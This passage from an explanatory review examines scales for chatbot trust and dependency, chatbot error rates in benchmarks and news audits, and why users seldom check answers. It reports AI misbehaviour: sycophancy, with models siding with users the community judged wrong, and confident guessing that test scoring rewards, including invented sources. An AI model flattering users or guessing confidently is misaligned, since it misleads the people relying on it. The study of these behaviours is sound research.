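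The researchers then compared two models of the answers, one with a single factor and one with separate factors for trust and distrust. They judged fit partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below 0.06. The single-factor model met neither threshold, with a CFI of 0.887 and an RMSEA of 0.157. The two-factor model fit better, with a CFI of 0.952, but its RMSEA of 0.103 was still too high. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of the −1 that would make them perfect opposites.

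Positive feelings also correlated with trust (0.41) but only weakly and negatively with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32).

A user can score high on both trust and distrust because a chatbot does some things well and others badly. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks the scientific references it supplies. They consider this the best of the four possible combinations, provided that each attitude matches what the chatbot can do.

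Averaging all the items into a single number after reverse-scoring can give someone with good evidence both for and against trusting a chatbot the same middling score as a newcomer with almost no evidence either way.

The two factors may also come from the wording. People sometimes skim or misread negative statements, so the five unfavourable items could group together even if distrust were only a lack of trust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but still think theory supports the distinction. The emotional differences are some further evidence, but the mood questionnaire also had positive and negative items, so the same answering habits could explain part of the pattern. No one watched a chatbot that was good at one task and bad at another. It is therefore plausible, but not yet well established, that a user can have high trust and high distrust at the same time.

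### From trust scores to intentions and behaviour

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors when they tested the Jian scale. In their first study, the statement about being wary fitted both factors about equally well, with loadings of 0.40 and 0.48. They still averaged all twelve items because answers were highly consistent (alpha of at least 0.94). Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against averaging. Two closely related groups of items can also produce a high alpha, so consistency alone doesn't show that the items should be averaged.

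McGrath and colleagues tested whether the scores predict willingness to rely on AI. In each of their first two studies, 270 people read a short story about one AI application. In one story, an AI assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan. In the version where it performed badly, the plan had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. In another, the assistant had put companies that paid for placement at the top of its list. Participants rated their trust, then said whether they would follow the system's recommendation.

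The researchers first predicted these intentions from age, gender, education, a general tendency to trust people or machines, and whether the story portrayed the system positively or negatively. These factors accounted for 32% to 64% of the variation, depending on the application. Adding the trust score raised the figure to between 70% and 88%. People's general tendency to trust other people mostly had no clear link to their trust in the AI.

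Twelve items are too many to ask repeatedly while someone is using a system, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version, the S-TIAS. It keeps the statements that the user is confident in the AI assistant, that the assistant is reliable and that the user can trust it. They compared it with the full scale in two more studies, each with about 90 people per form. When the story was about performance, adding the trust score raised the variation explained from 63% to 85% with the short form and from 54% to 80% with the full one. When it was about honesty, the figure rose from 51% to 88% with the short form and from 58% to 76% with the full one.

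The short form predicted intentions at least as well as the full form, but it contains no distrust items, so someone who trusts her chatbot and is also suspicious of it gets the same score as someone who trusts it without reservation. Scores on the two forms also aren't interchangeable. The badly performing assistant averaged 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full form.

These strong predictions are weaker evidence about reliance than they seem. Participants read a few sentences about an imaginary experience, said whether they could trust the assistant, and then said whether they would follow its recommendation, but they never had to choose a phone plan. The two sets of questions are so similar that the answers would probably agree even if real behaviour did not. McGrath and colleagues point out that social influences and practical difficulties can keep people from acting on their intentions,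 and they call for studies of actual behaviour.

Kohn and colleagues, discussing work by Lee and Moray, note that self-confidence may be one reason why reliance does not always change when trust does. Lee and Moray asked operators how much they trusted an automatic controller and how confident they were that they could do the task themselves. The idea is that people rely on the machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose Nora rates her trust in the chatbot at 6 out of 10 for medicines and her own knowledge at 2. She is likely to follow its advice. For commas, she might rate the chatbot 9 and herself 10, so she would rely on it less and keep her own punctuation, even though she trusts it more about commas than about medicines.

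Researchers can measure people's behaviour directly by recording how often they agree with a system, hand tasks over to it, check its output or stake money on it in an economic game. Checking is the most important of these for measuring complete dependence, because two users can both follow an answer when only one of them has checked it. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Scharowski and colleagues measured any of these behaviours.

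### When agreement counts as dependency

Other researchers base their questionnaires on addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has eleven items adapted from psychiatric criteria, including preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control, so a high score clearly indicates a problem. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) object that these questionnaires usually combine different kinds of reliance into one measure of severity. Someone who uses a chatbot heavily to save time can get the same score as someone who uses it because they are lonely.

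The scale they translated, the LLM-D12, measures two kinds of dependency separately. Six statements measure instrumental dependency, or reliance on a chatbot for tasks and decisions. Another six, including "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion", measure relationship dependency, or reliance on it for company. People answer from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), with no neutral option. One statement, that the user treats the chatbot solely as a tool, is reverse-scored.

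Tran and colleagues gave the Spanish version to 386 people in Spain, about four fifths of whom mainly used ChatGPT. Alpha was 0.86 for instrumental dependency and 0.85 for relationship dependency, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 in Britain and 0.85 and 0.90 in an Arab sample. Two factors fitted the Spanish answers much better than one, and they correlated at about 0.57. The fit was not especially good (CFI 0.91, RMSEA 0.10), but Tran and colleagues considered it acceptable overall. The statement about using the chatbot solely as a tool had the weakest loading, at 0.48. Its Spanish wording also covers not sharing feelings and not expecting to be understood, so a person who agrees with only part of it has no good answer.

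Some of the statements are remarkably close to those that Madsen and Gregor count as trust:

| Raises the trust score (Madsen and Gregor) | Raises the dependency score (LLM-D12) |
|---|---|
| "I would feel a sense of loss if the system was unavailable" | "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" |
| "I have a personal preference for making decisions with the system" | "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" |
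| "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself" | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" |

The paired statements don't match exactly. A person can miss a convenient tool without feeling uneasy about deciding alone, and she can believe the system over herself in one decision without becoming less confident in general. But Nora would probably give similar answers to both statements in each row. A company using the older questionnaire might take her answers as a sign that she had accepted its product, while a psychologist using the LLM-D12 might ask whether she could still manage without it.

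Like the HCTS's developers, Madsen and Gregor may have worried more about too little trust than too much, whereas the newer scales are for people who already use chatbots heavily. But Tran and colleagues don't regard dependency as harmful in itself. They say it may become problematic in some contexts, so a high LLM-D12 score is a reason to look further rather than a diagnosis.

Trust and dependency scores also rise together. Tran and colleagues measured how trustworthy people found their main chatbot with an eight-item questionnaire much like the PT-LLM-8. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, instrumental dependency was 0.28 standard deviations higher and relationship dependency 0.21 higher, with attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of thinking held constant. They interpret this as people relying on a chatbot because they have confidence in it. But they surveyed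 people only once, so people could equally come to trust a chatbot because they use it so much. People who enjoy hard thinking were not noticeably less dependent, which counts against seeing dependency as just mental laziness.

More frequent users scored higher on dependency, but even the heaviest users were far from the top of the scale. Those who used a chatbot several times a day averaged 18 out of 36 on instrumental dependency, or 3 per statement, which is slightly toward disagreement. Those who used one less than daily averaged 13.5. Both this survey and the PT-LLM-8 study admitted only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt that they depended on one significantly. They therefore exclude people who distrust chatbots enough to avoid them, and provide little evidence about under-reliance.

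### Scores without a measure of accuracy

When researchers control how well a system performs, trust scores can show whether users notice. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that answered correctly averaged 4.57 out of 7 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the one that answered wrongly averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. The wrong answers were easy to spot, such as that the sky is brown. The experiment therefore shows that the scale responds to errors people recognise, but it didn't test errors they miss. If the second chatbot had made subtle mistakes about drug interactions, many participants might have given it the same score as the first.

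Even the 4.57 is hard to interpret by itself, because no point on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" corresponds to being right 90% of the time. A cautious viewer had good reason to give a score well short of 7, since a few correct answers about mice and elephants are poor evidence about anything harder. But the chatbot in the video made no mistakes, so the same score could also be called undertrust.

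The PT-LLM-8 has the same limitation, although Yankouskaya and colleagues took its dimensions from TrustLLM, a framework whose developers tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. Researchers could compare users' ratings with the same model's test results to see, for instance, whether people who use a less truthful model rate it as less truthful. But a rating of 9 for truthfulness still wouldn't mean that the user expects nine answers in ten to be correct.

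Some older questionnaires ask participants to estimate reliability as a percentage. One by Ross, written for a simulated search-and-rescue task, asks what percentage of a teammate's responses the participant thinks were correct. Schaefer's questionnaire on robots asks what percentage of the time a robot will make errors or be dependable. Researchers can compare these estimates directly with the system's tested accuracy if the test questions resemble the user's own.

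Accuracy matters less for a statement such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". If Nora agrees, she feels uneasy deciding without the chatbot, whether it is right 80% or 99% of the time. A more accurate chatbot would make its advice safer to follow, but it wouldn't help her decide on a day when she couldn't use it.

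## How often chatbots are wrong and why the errors are hard to see

A chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask it, whether it can search the web and how the tester counts an answer of "I don't know". On one hard test of knowledge in October 2026, one of the best models answered about 5% of the questions wrong and another about 22%. When journalists checked chatbots' answers about the news in 2025, 45% had a significant problem, though often it was a missing or misleading source. Nora can't work out from these figures how likely her chatbot is to be wrong about sertraline and ibuprofen.

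### Answering from memory

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test that began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models can't search the web during the test, so it measures what they retained from training. For the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company removed questions that had become too easy.

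A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement in a model's output. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for each model, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The name is easy to misread because the rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100.

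Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

The table adds two OpenAI models that were evaluated on the older version of the test. The GPT-5.5 figures come from results Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, and the GPT-5 figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper in which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test. The accuracy figures are as published, and the other numbers are calculated from the published scores. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

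| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 (older version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (older version) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |

When Carbon gives a full answer, it is wrong about one time in 14, compared with one in four for Fable 5.1, so Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check the answers. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly overall, which would rank it above Carbon on accuracy alone, and someone who can check every answer might prefer it.

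Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, when it was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so Fable 5.1's 22% is probably far above its error rate in ordinary use.

SimpleQA Verified is another set of short factual questions, meant to test what a model learned in training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of them correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions it got wrong and how many it declined to answer. On a separate set of factual questions in several languages, 12.1% of its answers were incorrect.

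### Everyday questions

OpenAI has tested its models on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using another AI model with web access to look for errors. Aigazine reports from the system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking that when the model could browse the web, 0.8% of its claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Without browsing, OpenAI put that share at 10.9%. Neither rate penalizes a model for declining to answer, because a reply that makes no claims can't add to the errors.

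The error rate per claim is much lower than the rate per response because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a response with eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one error. Nora acts on a whole answer, so the rate per response matters more to her. Both figures come from the company and leave out any errors the grading model missed.

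OpenAI has publicised relative improvements for some newer models. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, it claims that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. This could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, so a patient can't tell from this figure alone how often the newer model is wrong.

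Independent testers have found more errors, partly because they choose questions where errors matter. The British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about personal finance and scored Gemini highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity lowest, at 58%. ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent people tracing a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

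For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political subjects. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from day to day, so a user who gets a correct answer one day can't assume she would get it on another.

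### Answers about the news

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which could draw on web pages. In May and June 2025, they asked 30 core questions in 14 languages and told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. They rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

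At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and confusion of opinion with fact (6%). Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy.

The 45% counts answers with significant issues, not all of which were false. Gemini raised the figure considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have added to the sourcing problems, since Gemini often credited the broadcaster for a claim while linking to another source or giving no link. The judges also had a stake in the result, because they were assessing how assistants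 treated their own employers' work. The Canadian broadcaster CBC is among the companies suing OpenAI over copyright.

The study tested versions of the assistants that are now old, and assistants were already improving. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. But Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, had results close to those of the earlier studies. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

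An answer can also mislead even when every fact in it is right, and a test that checks only individual facts would miss this. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots in three audits often had their facts right but handled context and judgement badly, which could make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

The assistants in the EBU and BBC study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. Refusals also fell in audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, from 31% of questions in August 2024 to none a year later. Euronews (2025) reported that about a third of the answers contained false information by then. The rate was 10% for Claude and 46% for Perplexity, which had made no false claims in the 2024 audit.

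### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation that begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper argues that the model would learn to produce some false sentences even if every sentence in that text were true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that never produced false statements would therefore be good at recognising them. But some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's name gives no clue to her birthday, so if the training text never mentions the date, the model can't tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones.

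Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The sorting error rate is calculated on a mix of statements, half valid and half false. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly and δ is close to zero, it will produce a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

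"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates a pretrained model's minimum error rate from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many texts mention it, but a private person's birthday may appear only in an obituary.

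Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because developers want high scores on tests graded like school exams. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Suppose the scoring gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering scores *p* points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

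Now suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points. Answering earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points. This is greater than zero when *p* + *kp* is greater than *k*, which means that the model should answer only if

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

To set a chosen confidence threshold *t*, the tester works backwards and makes the penalty *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by its own formula that would set the threshold at 67%.)

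Take two models that each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 70 | 4 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model scores higher even though it gave 24 false answers. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a model still gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Nora probably wouldn't want advice about bleeding risk that has a 51% chance of being correct, but a model tuned to that test would probably give it to her.

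### Objections and later work

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and outputting "I don't know" for everything else, though it would make a poor chatbot. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include saying "I don't know" when an answer exists.

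Exam-style tests are not the only reason chatbots guess. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New scoring rules for tests would not remove that incentive. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which can reward its chatbots for declining to answer during training, regardless of what public rankings reward.

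There is some evidence that models could better judge when not to answer. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 by reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers matched fairly well how often those answers were correct, but they matched less well afterwards. So a model may contain useful information about its own uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text Nora reads.

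*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) develops the proposal further. It calls for existing tests to state the penalty for errors in their instructions, so that testers can see whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher. The gains on AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, fit the paper's theory, but newer models have also learned more facts, and nobody has separated the two effects.

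### Why average accuracy misleads

Chatbots make more errors on some kinds of question than on others. In the EBU and BBC study, significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. When news changes quickly, chatbots can draw on outdated pages. Even a published correction may not help, since Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims before and after it had fact-checked them.

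Users are also less likely to notice errors on rare or specialised subjects. Suppose people ask a chatbot 900 questions about common drugs and 100 about rare drug combinations. It answers 98% of the common questions correctly and 60% of the rare ones. Users notice two thirds of the errors about common drugs, because the leaflet in the packet or a friend contradicts the chatbot, but only a tenth of the errors about rare combinations.

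| | Common drugs | Rare combinations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong, and the user doesn't notice | 6 | 36 | 42 |

The chatbot's average accuracy is 94.2%, but users notice only 16 errors in 1,000 answers and so might put it at 98.4%. The gap is much larger on questions involving rare combinations, where accuracy is 60% but users notice only four errors in 100 answers and so might put it at 96%. These questions make up a tenth of the total but account for 36 of the 42 errors that nobody notices.

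The chatbot's average accuracy also depends on who is asking. If a patient has an unusual condition and half of their questions concern rare combinations, the same chatbot is right only 79% of the time.

A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. But two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A user who didn't already know the story might have believed Gemini.

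### What a cited source guarantees

A citation gives the user somewhere to check, but the link may not work or the page may not contain the claim. The page may also be out of date or unsuitable as a source.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article for each. He told them they could search the web. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links he received led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles fully supported the chatbot's summary. That is 17% of all the links and 46% of those that led to an article. These figures rest on one person's judgement of local news in one province, and the rates may be quite different for other subjects.

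The EBU and BBC study found significant sourcing problems in 15% of answers from Copilot and Perplexity, 24% from ChatGPT and 72% from Gemini. These figures include answers with no sources, so they measure more than how often citations fail to support a claim. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

Some links only made an answer look well researched, and Yle's journalists called these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Several assistants also produced convincing links to pages that didn't exist, much like the invented cases lawyers have cited in court filings.

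A chatbot's answer can mislead even when the page it cites contains the claim. In a response to the BBC, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity used a satirical column as a source on why people hate Tesla, without labelling it as satire. A user would have to open the page and notice its date or tone to catch either error. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all.

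## Why users accept answers without checking

Users who checked every claim a chatbot made would lose most of the time they hoped to save. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Users therefore have to choose what to check, and leaving an answer unchecked is often sensible. They can choose badly if they underestimate how often chatbots make errors, which some features of chatbots encourage them to do.

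### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the checking cost. A user who accepts the answer unchecked loses *p* × *L* on average. If she checks, she always pays *c*, and she still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the check misses the error. Her average cost is then

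*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Checking is cheaper than not checking when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. *L* and *c* have to be in the same unit, such as pounds or minutes.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a missed error costs Nora 50, while a check costs 2 and catches 80% of errors. The table compares a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 3% of the time.

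| | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that a check prevents | 4 | 1.2 |
| Average total cost if she checks | 3 | 2.3 |
| Average total cost if she doesn't | 5 | 1.5 |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Don't check |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers | 2% | 3% |

With the better chatbot, Nora stops checking and acts on 3% wrong answers instead of 2%. She is still better off, because her total loss from errors and checking falls from 3 to 1.5. So if people miss more errors after a chatbot improves, they haven't necessarily become careless.

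With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when *p* is above 5%, which is *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so if Nora would lose 500 instead of 50 from a wrong answer, she should check whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. Wrong answers can do serious harm. Jaidka and Cai mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion.

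Now suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time but Nora believes it is wrong only 2% of the time. She thinks a check would prevent an average loss of 0.8, which is less than the 2 she would lose by checking, so she skips it. Her reasoning is sound, but because she underestimates *p*, she loses an average of 5 per answer instead of the 1 she expects. Checking would have reduced her total loss to 3.

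People can also be wrong about *d*. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted a second AI source tended to answer more accurately, but those who searched the web did not. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The rule ignores this possibility because it assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

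When *d* is near zero, no check is worth doing. Nora then has to accept the answer, do without it or find another source. If *p* is 0.10 and *L* is 50, she loses 5 on average by accepting the answer, so she should do without it if she would lose less than 5 that way. She would probably lose very little by taking paracetamol instead of ibuprofen for her back pain.

### Confident wording and long answers

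Nora has to estimate *p*, often from the answer's wording alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice exam questions, and others were trivia.

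On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so their trust had what Lee and See call poor resolution. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, participants gave the correct one a higher probability of being right about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

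In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with a statement that the model was sure of its answer, others that it was somewhat sure or not sure. Participants had more confidence in an answer when the stated certainty was higher. With one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants also had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A long answer can therefore lower a user's estimate of *p* while *p* itself stays the same.

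One reason may be that people more readily believe what is easy to read, and chatbots write smoothly even when they are wrong. Jaidka and Cai cite experiments in which people rated statements as more truthful when they were in a clear font, and sayings as more accurate when they rhymed.

The models in the Steyvers study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may therefore overestimate accuracy by a different amount with newer models or easier questions. The effect of length probably still applies, because it concerns how people read.

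*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied what people do when a chatbot sounds more or less certain. Participants in a trivia game saw a question and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer or say they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and got none for looking it up, but their score didn't affect their pay.

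In one of the three experiments, 50 people answered questions on college mathematics, algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Depending on the subject, they relied on the agent 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain, 50% to 60% when it sounded fairly sure and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure. They relied on it a little more for mathematics and algebra than for the other subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

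The effect of a phrase can also depend on how confident the agent usually sounds. In another experiment, participants relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's..." about five percentage points more often when the agent usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain. A chatbot that hedges most of its answers may therefore make users more likely to rely on the ones it hedges less.

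Chatbots often sound sure when they are wrong, partly because developers have rewarded confident guesses, so users often lack a reasonable cue to rely less on a wrong answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants played a similar game with an agent called Marvin and relied heavily on it by default. Few of them could answer the questions themselves, such as naming the capital of Palau. According to Zhou and colleagues, people rarely override an answer stated plainly with no sign of doubt, which is how chatbots give many of their answers.

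Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, audited the Rel-A.I. results on the five subjects while testing whether language models could replace the human participants. The models they tested were poor substitutes. They point out that Zhou and colleagues published only average rates, without individual participants' choices or a record of which phrase went with which question. Other researchers therefore can't tell how much a few consistent participants or a few easy questions contribute to a difference in those rates.

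Wang and Hu estimated the uncertainty by treating every choice as independent. Only eight of the 30 comparisons between subject areas then showed a clear difference, all of them between mathematics or algebra and philosophy, religion or law. The evidence for an effect of certain-sounding wording is much stronger, because the average gap between certain and unsure wording was about 77 points. Wang and Hu report that AI research agents helped substantially with their experiments and manuscript, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the published rates.

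### Flattery and agreement

A chatbot that agrees with its user can seem more reliable than it is. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

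Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed half of the chatbots to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

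Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. In this experiment and in another where people imagined being in a conflict, they rated the agreeable version's performance 6% to 8% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists the four qualities that participants rated for performance, and the first is whether the system "is dependable". So a chatbot can get a higher score on a dependence item just by taking the user's side.

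The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues also measured trust and intentions, not whether anyone checked the advice. It is unclear what would count as checking advice about a quarrel with a friend. The user could ask the friend or somebody who knows them both, but can't look up the answer, so *d* is often low for these questions. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought it came from a person, but it influenced both groups about equally.

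Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose Nora is 60% sure that ibuprofen is safe with her antidepressant, and she asks the chatbot why the combination is safe. It gives her a reason. She thinks she would come across a reason like that nine times in ten if the combination were safe and three times in ten if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82.

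A second reason of the same kind would raise her confidence to 93%. But the chatbot would have given reasons whether or not its answer was right, because she asked for them. The reasons are therefore not evidence about the drugs, and her confidence should have stayed at 60%.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it with a puzzle in which participants tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Participants who got examples from GPT with its default behaviour became slightly more confident over three rounds, by 5.4 points on average. Others got random sequences of even numbers, which could contradict a guess that was too narrow. In that group, 29.5% discovered the rule, nearly five times the share in the default GPT group.

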